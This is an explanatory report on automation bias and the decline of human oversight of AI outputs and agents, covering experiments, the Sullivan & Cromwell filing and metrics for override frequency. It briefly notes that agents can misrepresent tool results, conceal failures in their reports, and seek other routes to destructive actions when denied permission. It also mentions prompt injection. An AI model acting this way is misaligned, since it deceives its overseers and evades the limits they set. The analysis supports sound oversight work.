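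When the score was too harsh, the experts let more of the error stand if they thought an AI had made it, and the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label. The label made no detectable difference when the score was too lenient. The 22% is relative, so if experts left a gap of ten points after a harsh score labeled as a person's, they would leave about 12 after the same score labeled as an AI's. It doesn't show how much of the original error they corrected in either case.

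The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to the experts' impressions of the algorithm. Experts who saw a harsh AI score credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility, perhaps because harshness looks like rigour. Those who saw a lenient AI score were less impressed and corrected it more strictly. This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers randomized the labels and the scores but not the impressions.

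If people defer to AI more when it errs in one direction, an average across all errors can hide who is harmed. Suppose a school's AI gives equal numbers of overly harsh and overly lenient marks, with errors of similar size. Averaging the two would make the effect of the AI label look about half as large as it was for harsh marks, and would hide that the label disadvantaged only the harshly marked students. A bank might check whether its fraud analysts correct scores that wrongly incriminate customers as readily as scores that wrongly clear them, though the experiment with teachers doesn't show whether they do.

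In the grading experiment, the AI label mattered for only one of the two kinds of error. This also complicates the finding from the trust game described earlier, in which advice to cooperate had a significant effect only when it was labeled as coming from an AI. The label's effect varied, so experts don't seem to have a fixed tendency to believe machines over people.

### Expertise, time pressure and difficulty

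The evidence on whether expertise protects people from automation bias is mixed. Among the pathologists, more experienced people relied less on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up the four bands of experience, or about 0.18 between those with under five years and those with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, though, so the comparison is mostly among people with at least five years' experience. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident during the assisted round relied on it more.

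Experts may also supervise agents differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a major US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's work, but they finished less. Similarly, in usage data from Anthropic, people with expertise in the subject at hand succeeded more often with Claude Code and recovered more easily from errors. Neither study randomly assigned people to delegate or to check, so experts' better results may be due as much to their knowledge as to their checking.

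In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably changed the agent's influence, according to IT之家. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but not one large enough to make experienced analysts independent of the agent.

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes two further cases in which skill did not help. When 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the tool, though six people are too few for a firm conclusion. In a property valuation experiment, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on a manipulated listing price as heavily as undergraduates did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents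 largely denied it.

These findings conflict less if expertise helps mainly by giving the reviewer a specific reason to disagree. A pathologist can see from the cells that 40% is too high, but an analyst choosing between two sound statistical methods can see nothing wrong with the agent's choice, however experienced they are. The estate agents don't fit this explanation well, because the listing price swayed them even though they could judge the property by its features. An organization would be unwise to rely on reviewers' seniority alone.

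Time pressure had a clearer effect on reliance than on the number of harmful errors. With the countdown running, the pathologists' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. These errors seemed worse under pressure, with a mean distance from the truth of 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but the distances varied so widely that a difference of this size between two sets of 19 could easily be chance. A ten-second countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a long queue of cases at the end of a shift.

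Other studies disagree about whether time pressure makes people depend more or less on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one that found more dependence and another that found less in time-critical situations. Some people in a hurry may ignore advice because it takes time to consult. More time is not a dependable remedy, since the analyst who had a 40-minute plan still abandoned parts of it.

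The difficulty of a task, considered separately from the difficulty of checking, matters less than one might expect. The medical students described earlier made many more prescribing errors with wrong computer advice even in simple scenarios, where they could have looked up the answer. Estimating tumour cells is hard, and counting them one by one would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work. In the farming analysis, looking things up could not have shown which option was right. People probably defer more when checking takes more work, and Rosbach and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why automation bias also occurs in people who have only one task. No experiment described here varied the effort of checking while holding everything else constant, and the three studies measured deference too differently for a comparison of their rates to test this explanation.

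Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret than these experiments. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 software developers in 103 projects before and after AI agents began contributing code. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as would be expected from complacency. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. AI may have contributed to those trends, since developers can use AI tools privately in projects where no agent submits code. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code somewhat more and wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes.

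## How an organization loses its ability to catch AI errors

A wrong output usually does its harm only after it gets past the reviewers. The expected number that do so, per case, is

e(1 − d),

where e is the AI's error rate and d is the reviewers' catch rate. Better AI lowers e. But people who seldom see an error tend to check less, so d may fall too. The invented figures below show how this can play out over 10,000 cases.

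| | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI, careful reviewers | 5% | 80% | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Better AI, complacent reviewers | 2% | 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Much better AI, complacent reviewers | 1% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |

With the better AI, the organization makes itself less safe. The AI produces 60% fewer errors, but 80% more errors get past the reviewers. With the much better AI, the reviewers are just as inattentive, but the organization ends up slightly safer than it was at the start. So an organization doesn't always become less safe when it stops questioning its AI.

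Let e₁ and d₁ be the old rates and e₂ and d₂ the new ones. More errors get through if

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁) > e₁/e₂.

The rate of uncaught errors rises only if the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate fell from 5% to 2%, a factor of 2.5, while the share missed grew from 20% to 90%, a factor of 4.5. The rate of uncaught errors would have stayed the same if reviewers had caught 50% of errors.

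Complacency can do only limited damage, because reviewers can't miss more than 100% of errors. If they catch 80% at first, the share they miss can grow at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. So once the AI's error rate drops from 5% to below 1%, fewer errors get through than before even if nobody checks anything. If the reviewers caught only 30% to begin with, the same is true of any error rate below 3.5%. Complacency can therefore do the most damage in organizations whose checking was good.

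Complacent reviewers also spoil fewer correct outputs. If the careful reviewers wrongly changed 2% of correct outputs, they spoiled 190 and missed 100 errors, for a total of 290 mistakes. If that rate fell to 0.2% with the better AI, reviewers would spoil only about 20 correct outputs and miss 180 errors, and the total would drop to 200. Whether that is safer depends on what each mistake costs. At $1,000 for a missed error and $100 for a spoiled output, the loss still rises from $119,000 to $182,000.

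### Severe errors and shared causes

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. A better measure of expected loss is e(1 − d) times the harm done by one error, calculated for each kind of error and then added up. By this measure, the much better AI, which let through 90 errors instead of 100, can have the higher expected loss.

Suppose ten of the older AI's 500 errors would each cost $100,000 and the rest $500. Careful reviewers miss two severe errors and 98 minor ones, for a loss of $249,000. If the much better AI has eliminated only minor errors, ten of its 100 errors are still severe. Complacent reviewers miss nine of those and 81 minor ones, for a loss of $940,500. The loss would be smaller if the AI had improved most on severe errors, or if reviewers saved their attention for cases with a lot at stake. An organization can't tell from its overall error rate which of these has happened.

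One AI system can also repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur, whereas clerks working separately tend to make different mistakes. This doesn't change the average number of missed errors, but it makes the worst days worse. A payments company that could easily correct two wrong transfers a week might never recover the money from 90 made in one afternoon.

Repetition makes a fault easier to discover. If reviewers had an independent 10% chance of catching each of 100 identical errors, they would almost certainly catch at least one. Catching one protects the organization only if someone then looks for the same fault in other cases. Repetition doesn't help if every reviewer misses the fault for the same reason, such as relying on the same outdated reference.

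### Speed targets and staff cuts

An organization can lower its catch rate without anyone becoming careless. A reviewer who needs 12 minutes for a proper check can do 40 in an eight-hour day. If a manager sets a target of 60, the reviewer can meet it by checking 36 cases properly and giving the other 24 two minutes each. If proper checks catch 80% of errors and two-minute checks catch none, the overall catch rate falls from 80% to 48%. This drop would cancel the benefit of cutting the AI's error rate from 5% to 2%, because 104 errors in 10,000 cases would get through instead of 100.

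Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight instead. They also recommend against using reviewers who benefit when the output is approved. For instance, a salesperson paid for each loan has a reason not to examine an AI's favorable credit assessment too closely.

Staff cuts have a similar effect to higher targets but are harder to reverse. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes internal Amazon documents that mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted changes to the company's software. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by adding reviews by senior engineers. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a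 critical commentary, objects that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon has been laying off by the thousands. This objection doesn't show that the layoffs caused the incidents, but a company can't add reviews indefinitely while cutting the staff who can do them.

The danger is greatest if the AI gets worse again, because its error rate can jump overnight and hiring and training reviewers takes months. The organization with the much better AI missed 90 errors in 10,000 cases. If the AI's error rate returned to 5% while reviewers still caught only 10% of errors, the organization would miss 450, compared with 100 before it adopted that AI.

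### Who answers for the checking

People may also check less if nobody will ask them about it. Le and Kunz tested this in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), which reports six experiments with 1,370 participants. Participants imagined having a service job, read the correct facts and then reviewed AI-generated work that contained errors.

In the first experiment, participants worked for a marketing agency and accepted or rejected four social media posts for a clothing shop. Two posts were accurate. The third wrongly listed the shop as open around the clock, and the fourth advertised free shipping on every order, though the offer applied only to orders over $50. The researchers told one group to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. They told the other group that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go to the client without a manager's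 review.

For each point less accountable participants felt, they scored 0.30 points higher on a measure of complacency. With each extra point of complacency, the odds of accepting the false opening hours were about 75% higher, and the odds of accepting the false shipping offer were about 60% higher. Complacency made no significant difference to whether they accepted the accurate posts.

In an experiment with 160 retail workers, an AI summary of customer reviews claimed that customers liked the color options, which none of the reviews mentioned. Workers who felt less accountable were again more complacent, and complacent workers were more likely to accept the summary. Years of retail experience made no significant difference. Workers who felt readier to use AI were more likely to accept the false summary, with the odds about doubling for each additional point of readiness.

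Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the primary driver of AI complacency, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They randomly assigned the instructions, but their main analyses used how accountable each participant felt. A conscientious person may feel accountable and check carefully whatever the instructions say. In the marketing experiment, the instructions barely changed that feeling, which averaged 6.07 out of 7 in one group and 5.63 in the other. Based on the paper's coefficients, that difference would change the odds of accepting the false opening hours by only about 8% through its effect on complacency. In a later experiment about a car dealer's promotional email, the gap between the groups was nearly three points, and the same calculation gives about 30%.

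In a summary for general readers, Kunz and Le write that overconfidence in AI is not the main cause. In the car dealer experiment, people who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not rely significantly more on the AI's supposed expertise. But the difference between complacency and reliance on expertise as routes to accepting an error fell just short of statistical significance, so overconfidence may still matter.

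Accountability seemed to matter most under pressure. In an experiment about a refund, the AI's report left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. The link between feeling less accountable and being more complacent was clear only among people who had both a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks. This suggests that a manager who raises the workload should also pay more attention to whether anyone reviews employees' checks of the AI's work.

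Whether complacent people accept an AI's error may also depend on what they are accountable for. In the last experiment, an AI-written letter attributed a television fault to the customer's home power supply, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible defect in the television. The researchers told some participants that their performance depended on following the claims procedure, and others that it depended on the result. Complacent participants were more inclined than others to accept the AI's error, but only in the group accountable for following the procedure. Le and Kunz suggest that people can mistake completing the steps for checking whether the content is right.

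Employers can hold people responsible for results only if they learn what the results were. A bank may hear from an innocent customer whose account it closed, but it may never learn that an analyst cleared a money mule. In that case, the analyst is in practice accountable only for finishing the file.

### Shared checks and the Sullivan & Cromwell filing

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through, because each reviewer may relax when the other is there. People feel less responsible for a task when others share it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. One careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors would miss 100 of the older AI's 500. Two reviewers who each catch 80% independently would together miss only 20, but if each catches only 50%, they would miss 125.

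Le and Kunz found some evidence of this in an experiment about a medical clinic, where an AI scheduler had ignored a doctor's request for a break. Among participants who believed they were part of a closely connected team, the more complacent were less willing to oversee the AI's output. Among those who believed they worked alone, complacency made no significant difference. The experiment measured willingness to check, not errors caught. The instructions also told team members that mistakes could disrupt the clinic and told the others that mistakes would matter little, so the groups differed in more than teamwork. The higher stakes probably don't explain the result, because they would normally encourage checking.

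Two layers of checking at Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious US law firm, failed to catch AI errors in the same document. On April 9, 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court in a case involving the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Nine days later, it apologized to the judge in a letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), because the motion contained AI "hallucinations", or invented material.

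The firm's manual required lawyers to independently check everything they received from an AI program. Before using the tools, they had to complete two training modules, which included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The firm's ordinary citation review then missed the AI's errors, along with others that appeared to be at least partly manual. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, who represented the Prince Group, alerted the firm to the problem.

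The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports around three dozen errors in total, including apparently invented passages attributed to real cases. AI did not cause all of them. The firm's list corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion, and the remaining corrections are to other documents in which the firm found no AI-related errors.

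According to the letter, the firm tracked and verified whether lawyers had completed the training. The letter mentions no similar record of whether they had checked the AI's output. A firm can know that all its lawyers completed a course on verification and still not know how much they verify. The motion was an emergency filing, so the lawyers may have been short of time, though the letter doesn't give that as a reason.

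A single case can't show how often such failures occur, or whether the firm checked citations better before it used AI. The errors came to light when the opposing lawyers, who stood to gain from finding mistakes, read the motion independently. A company that uses AI for internal decisions usually has no opponent with the same motive to check its work.

### How skipped checks become normal

An organization's written rules can stay strict while its accepted practice drifts away from them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for this in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Those shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable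 risk. A seal failed on the Challenger launch, which took place on an unusually cold morning. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly did not think they were breaking rules, because each decision went only a little further than the one before.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the idea to AI. Rehberger is particularly concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Companies let their systems act on text from untrusted sources, and usually nothing bad happens. Over time, the companies become less careful or stop human oversight altogether. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

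A team's complacency can last longer than one person's. An analyst who skips files may still know that the bank expects them to read each one. But once the whole team decides cases from the score, new analysts learn to do the job that way, and replacing any one person changes little. A manager who compares an analyst with colleagues will also find nothing unusual.

Relaxing a check isn't always deviance, however. Checking less may be sensible if an organization has measured its AI's errors and found that they have become rare and minor. It is a problem when the only evidence is that nobody has complained. The organization may then know less about its errors than the shuttle engineers knew about their damaged seals, which they could inspect after a flight, because an AI error that nobody looks for may leave no visible trace.

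### Approving what agents do

AI agents make these problems worse because they can request approval so often. If one person supervises agents that complete 40 tasks a day, each with 50 steps, and every step needs approval, the supervisor has 2,000 decisions to make in eight hours, or about 14 seconds for each. If 0.2% of steps contain a harmful error, nearly one task in ten will have at least one, but 499 of every 500 requests will be harmless, so a supervisor working at this pace is likely to develop approval fatigue.

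Mitchell and colleagues point out that a person supervising an agent is usually pursuing their own goal while also judging the agent's accuracy, following its plan and anticipating the consequences of each step. The material they need for this is long and scattered, and the agent produces it faster than they can read it.

One way to cope is to read the agent's plan and trust that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Reading the plan saves time because it is much shorter than a record of every action, but the agent's actions can differ from it. A plan to "remove unused customer records" might be sensible, while the command the agent runs also deletes active ones. Agents can also call a real tool with the wrong settings, misrepresent what it returned or conceal a failure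 in their final report. To catch such errors, someone has to compare the agent's account with the log of its actions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when it fails. A later section examines how much skill people actually lose. Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could also make the AI itself worse, because developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate an agent. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training can favor those qualities over correct work, which makes the next version harder to supervise. They present this loop as a possibility, and cite evidence that users prefer agreeable models, but do not measure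 the whole loop.

They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as they happen. That difference is real, though people may well adapt to it, whether in good ways or in bad ones such as approving every action.

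Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs can help, but these will not solve the problem by themselves, because people have to read them and have stopped reading closely. Explanations can also be wrong. Better tools would help if they reduced the amount to read, for instance by grouping related actions into one review or automatically checking things that need no human judgment. The paper recommends both, together with breaks and rotation between tasks, but does not test any of these measures.

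The last objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that oversight will be unnecessary. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated this and that perfect agents are unrealistic. But an organization can be safer without approvals even if its agents are imperfect. Their rate of harmful errors only has to fall below e(1 − d), the rate at which such errors used to get past the supervisors. If the supervisors were approving almost everything, a modest improvement in the agents would be enough.

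### Amazon's case for fewer approvals

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in an interview with The Register that organizations expect too much of human approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing...* quotes him: "Human-in-the-loop isn't necessarily the gold standard." He said people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false alarms.

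Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record whom it was acting for. If an agent's script takes a system down, whoever put the agent to work is responsible, even if nobody approved that step. Amazon also limits agents through fixed rules that prohibit destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task.

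Amazon's cloud business, AWS, takes a similar position in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which says that mass approval becomes reflexive and shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". It recommends controls outside the agent that block forbidden actions, because developers cannot rely on an AI model to enforce its own instructions. A person should still make the final decision about actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions or changes to valuable live data. Under AWS guidance on approvals, agents may read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and riskier changes need stricter approval.

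Amazon wants people to approve fewer steps, but still some. If only two of the 50 steps in each task needed approval, the supervisor's 2,000 daily decisions would fall to 80, leaving six minutes for each. Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it, so the two sides disagree less than the headline suggests. Both would probably object to treating a person's approval of every step as oversight.

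Selective approval depends on knowing in advance which steps are dangerous. Reading the outdated wiki at Amazon was the kind of harmless operation that an agent could perform without approval, but the advice it drew from the page led an engineer to cause an incident. Holding the engineer responsible might make colleagues more careful, but it would not undo the damage. Brandwine also describes agents that fixate on a destructive action, such as deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another way when they lack permission. The Next Web notes that none of Amazon's safeguards is foolproof. Amazon sells tools for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in this approach, though that doesn't make its criticism of mass approval wrong.

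AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened, then relaxing the approval requirements for a type of operation when the records show "sustained alignment". But people also override an agent less often when they stop checking its proposals, so an agent could seem ready for more independence without having improved. The record of what happened can correct that impression, but only for errors that someone eventually discovers.

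## What override frequency shows and hides

Override frequency takes almost no effort to collect, but it counts correct and incorrect overrides together and leaves out every error that reviewers accept. An organization therefore needs a fuller record to interpret it.

### What to record about each decision

A useful log records the AI's output and confidence score for each case, the reviewer's decision, the reason for any change, the time the reviewer took and the later outcome. Suppose a bank's AI puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% and recommends refusing a loan. The reviewer approves the loan after nine minutes because the income figure is out of date. Two years later, the applicant has repaid on time.

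Without the outcome, the bank knows only that the reviewer disagreed with the AI. One repaid loan proves little, because seven in ten applicants with a 30% risk of default would repay. To judge the reviewer's overrides, the bank would have to compare the outcomes of hundreds of them with the AI's predictions. If the reviewer instead refuses a loan that the AI recommended, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

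The log should also separate rejections, edits and bypasses. A rejection discards the output, and an edit keeps part of it. In a bypass, the reviewer decides without using the output, perhaps without opening it. The US guidance on bank models from 2011 covers all three. The version published by the FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator, describes model output that users have "ignored, altered, or reversed".

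Bypasses are the easiest to overlook. If reviewers never open 200 of 1,000 outputs and reject or change 48 of the other 800, the software may report an override frequency of 6%, although the reviewers left 20% of the outputs unread.

Edits are hard to count because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct. A reviewer who fixes one false sentence in a ten-sentence summary has accepted nine statements and overridden one. If every edited draft counts as an override, a team that only corrects punctuation will look vigilant. It is better to count only edits that change a fact, an amount or a decision. Reviewers may also accept a draft in the software and correct it after pasting it into a letter, so the organization should compare the AI's draft with the document it sent.

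Recording the reason for each override helps because some overrides have nothing to do with AI errors. A bank that wants to lend more to farmers may approve applicants just below the usual cut-off, even if it believes their scores. Such overrides should be counted separately. Reasons chosen from a menu are easy to analyse, but a hurried reviewer may pick the first one listed, so someone should occasionally compare the stated reasons with the files.

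Review time is weaker evidence. A reviewer who approves a 20-page file in eight seconds can't have read it, but one who takes 20 minutes may have spent the time on something else.

### How two very different teams get the same figure

An override is either a caught error or a wrongly changed correct output. Using the error rate e, the catch rate d and the false override rate f, the override frequency o is therefore

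o = e × d + (1 − e) × f.

In the invented example below, a careful team reviews a fairly accurate AI, and a complacent team reviews one that makes twice as many errors.

| | Careful team | Complacent team |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate (d) | 80% | 40% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 2% |
| Override frequency (o) | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Missed errors, as a share of all cases | 1% | 6% |

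Both teams catch errors in 4% of all cases, so their dashboards would look almost identical. But the complacent team lets through six times as many errors as the other team, because it catches fewer than half of a larger number of errors, while the other team catches most of a small number.

An auditor could expose the problem by taking 200 accepted outputs at random from each team and working out the correct answers. About two would be wrong for the careful team and 13 for the complacent one. Checking whether the overrides were justified wouldn't expose it, because about 68% of the careful team's overrides are right, compared with 69% of the complacent team's.

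By auditing both overrides and accepted outputs, the organization can calculate the AI's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate. The complacent team overrode 5.8% of cases, and 69% of those overrides corrected real errors, so the team caught errors in 4% of all cases. Auditors found errors in 6.4% of the accepted outputs, or 6% of all cases. The error rate is therefore 4% + 6% = 10%, and the catch rate is 4/10, or 40%. This works only if the auditors are better at finding errors than the reviewers. If they skim the same AI narrative, they will miss the same mistakes. Planted errors, covered in a later section, measure the catch rate directly.

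### Why override frequency rises or falls

A change in override frequency can have several causes, some of which call for opposite responses. The next table starts with the careful team and changes one thing at a time. Complacency lowers both d and f.

| | e | d | f | Override frequency | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 80% | 2% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Trust decay | 5% | 80% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
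| Worse AI | 8% | 80% | 2% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Complacency | 5% | 50% | 1% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Better AI | 2% | 80% | 2% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

A manager who sees overrides rise from 5.9% to about 8% can't tell from that figure whether reviewers are losing trust in the AI or the AI is getting worse. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more would help in the first case but would be dangerous in the second. Checking what share of the overrides are right can distinguish the two. In this example, that share falls from 68% to 48% if reviewers are losing trust and rises to 78% if the AI is getting worse.

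Overrides can also rise because the caseload changes. Suppose the AI gets 3% of simple cases wrong and 15% of complicated ones. If one case in six is complicated, the overall error rate is 5%. If a new client raises that share to five in twelve, the error rate becomes 8% and overrides rise to 8.2%, even though neither the AI nor the reviewers have changed. The bank may need more reviewers, but replacing the AI would be a mistake.

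A fall in overrides is more worrying because it looks like success. In the table, overrides drop to about 3.5% whether the AI improves or the reviewers become complacent, but complacency leaves more than six times as many missed errors. The share of overrides that are right can mislead a manager into thinking complacent reviewers are checking better. That share falls to 45% with the better AI, because there are fewer errors to catch, and rises to 72% with complacent reviewers, because they now change only the most obvious mistakes.

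Reviewing time helps a little in explaining a drop in overrides. If reviewing time also falls, complacency becomes a more likely explanation, though practice also makes people faster. Only a fresh check of accepted outputs can show whether reviewers are missing errors.

A fixed threshold is a poor substitute for this kind of reading. Anaptyss' *SR 11-7 Compliance*, a vendor's guide for banks, gives the example of an alert when overrides exceed 5% in a quarter. The careful team above would set off this alert, but would stop doing so once it became complacent. The guide also suggests looking for overrides concentrated among particular users or branches, which is more useful.

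### Splitting the figure and charting it

The overall override frequency may stay flat even if overrides become more frequent on business loans and less frequent on personal loans. Separate figures for each type of case reveal such changes. They also show whether a rise in the overall frequency comes from a change in the mix of cases. If it does, the frequency within each type stays about the same.

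Comparing reviewers' override frequencies is fair only if the reviewers receive similar cases. If senior staff receive the hardest cases, they may override more often just because their cases are harder. If the software assigns cases at random and one reviewer overrides 10% of 500 while another overrides 2% of 500, the gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show which reviewer is right.

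The direction of overrides matters too. The FDIC text warns that users are less likely to challenge a model's output when the output benefits them. A loan officer paid by volume might override 40 of the AI's refusals in a year and only two of its approvals. The total of 42 could look like healthy skepticism, even though the officer is barely checking the approvals.

Splitting by the AI's confidence is especially informative if the scores are well calibrated. Among outputs with a confidence of 80%, about 20% should be wrong. If reviewers override only 6% of them, they can't be catching more than 6/20, or 30%, of the errors, even if every override is right. In general,

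d ≤ o/e,

so a reliable estimate of the error rate puts a ceiling on the catch rate, without anyone rechecking individual cases. The calibration data must not come from the reviewers being assessed, however. If they confirm wrong outputs and the organization treats those confirmations as correct answers, the AI will look more accurate than it is and the ceiling will be too high.

To tell a real change from chance, an organization can use a control chart. It plots each period's override frequency around a baseline, with limits at

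o ± 3 × √(o(1 − o)/n),

where o is the baseline frequency and n is the number of cases in the period. Random variation alone seldom carries a point outside these limits. For the careful team's baseline of 5.9% and 500 cases a week, the limits are 2.7% and 9.1%. Neither the fall to 3.5% nor the rise to 8.3% would cross them in a typical week. With 2,000 cases a month, the limits narrow to 4.3% and 7.5%, and both changes would usually show.

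Small teams need to collect data for longer to detect a change. Analysts at the bank OCBC review about 100 cases a week and reject 11%. Their weekly limits would be about 2% and 20%, so the rejection rate could halve without crossing the lower limit. Over 13 weeks, the limits would be about 8% and 14%, and the same drop would cross the lower one. A common additional rule is to investigate when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the baseline, which can catch a smaller shift sooner.

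The lower limit deserves as much attention as the upper one. If a manager recalculates the baseline every quarter, it will shift as reviewers slowly become complacent, and nothing will ever look unusual. A better baseline comes from a period in which someone measured the catch rate and found it acceptable. Even then, a chart of override frequency could not distinguish the careful team's 5.9% from the complacent team's 5.8%.

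### Medication alerts and the opposite failure

Prescribing software is an example of a system that people override too often. It warns doctors when, for example, a drug may interact with another or be unsafe for a patient with weak kidneys. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and aren't AI in the modern sense, but clinicians, like people who use AI, have to decide whether to trust the output.

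Many overrides are sensible. An alert may warn of an allergy the patient doesn't have, or a drug combination the patient has taken safely for years. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 53% of alerts, and judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate.

That average hides a large difference between types of alert. Prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. For every 1,000 alerts of each type, prescribers inappropriately overrode about 60 allergy alerts and nearly 690 kidney alerts. A hospital that tracked only override frequency would see almost no difference between the two.

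With this formula, sensible and harmful overrides can add up to a very high override frequency. Suppose 90% of alerts are irrelevant to the patient, and clinicians dismiss 95% of those along with half of the relevant ones. The override frequency is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. Ordering clinicians to follow more alerts would make them act on irrelevant warnings. Removing two-thirds of the irrelevant alerts would cut the total number of alerts by 60% without removing any relevant ones, and would give clinicians more reason to read the rest.

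### Override frequency and the quality of decisions

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out what override frequency can reveal about the accuracy of final decisions. They considered yes-or-no decisions, in which overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. In their example, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a reviewer accepts seven of its ten recommendations. If the reviewer overrides the AI's three errors, every final decision is right. If the reviewer overrides three correct recommendations instead, only 40% of the decisions are right. A reviewer who overrides three in ten at random will be right 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% for accepting every recommendation.

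Their results imply that reviewers who override more than twice as many outputs as the AI gets wrong must make less accurate decisions than the AI, however good their judgment. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, this happens whenever reviewers override more than 10% of its outputs. Even if they caught every error, they would introduce more errors than they fixed.

Below that limit, reviewers improve accuracy only if they correct more outputs than they spoil:

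e × d > (1 − e) × f.

If an AI system gets 5% of outputs wrong and reviewers mistakenly change 2% of the correct ones, they must catch at least 38% of the errors to avoid lowering accuracy. If the system gets only 1% wrong, reviewers would lower accuracy even if they caught every error, because they would fix 1% of outputs and spoil nearly 2%. Review may still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a spoiled output. Setting reviewers an override target would be a bad way to fight complacency, since people who can't find enough real errors could meet it by changing correct outputs.

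Reviewers can also reach the same accuracy in very different ways. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding one of two kinds of explanation to an AI that is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, reviewers accept half of its outputs at random, and 50% of their decisions are right. Either explanation raises that to 60%. With one, reviewers accept only 30% of outputs and catch every error, but also reject many correct outputs. With the other, they accept 90% and catch no errors, so accuracy rises only because they override the AI less often. An organization that relies on reviewers to stop a rare, disastrous error would want to know which effect its explanations have.

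### Measuring who changes their mind

If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, an organization can measure how they respond to disagreement. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) proposes two ratios for this. Of the cases in which the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the reviewer switched to the AI's answer. Of the cases in which the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the reviewer kept their own answer. Both should be as close to 100% as possible.

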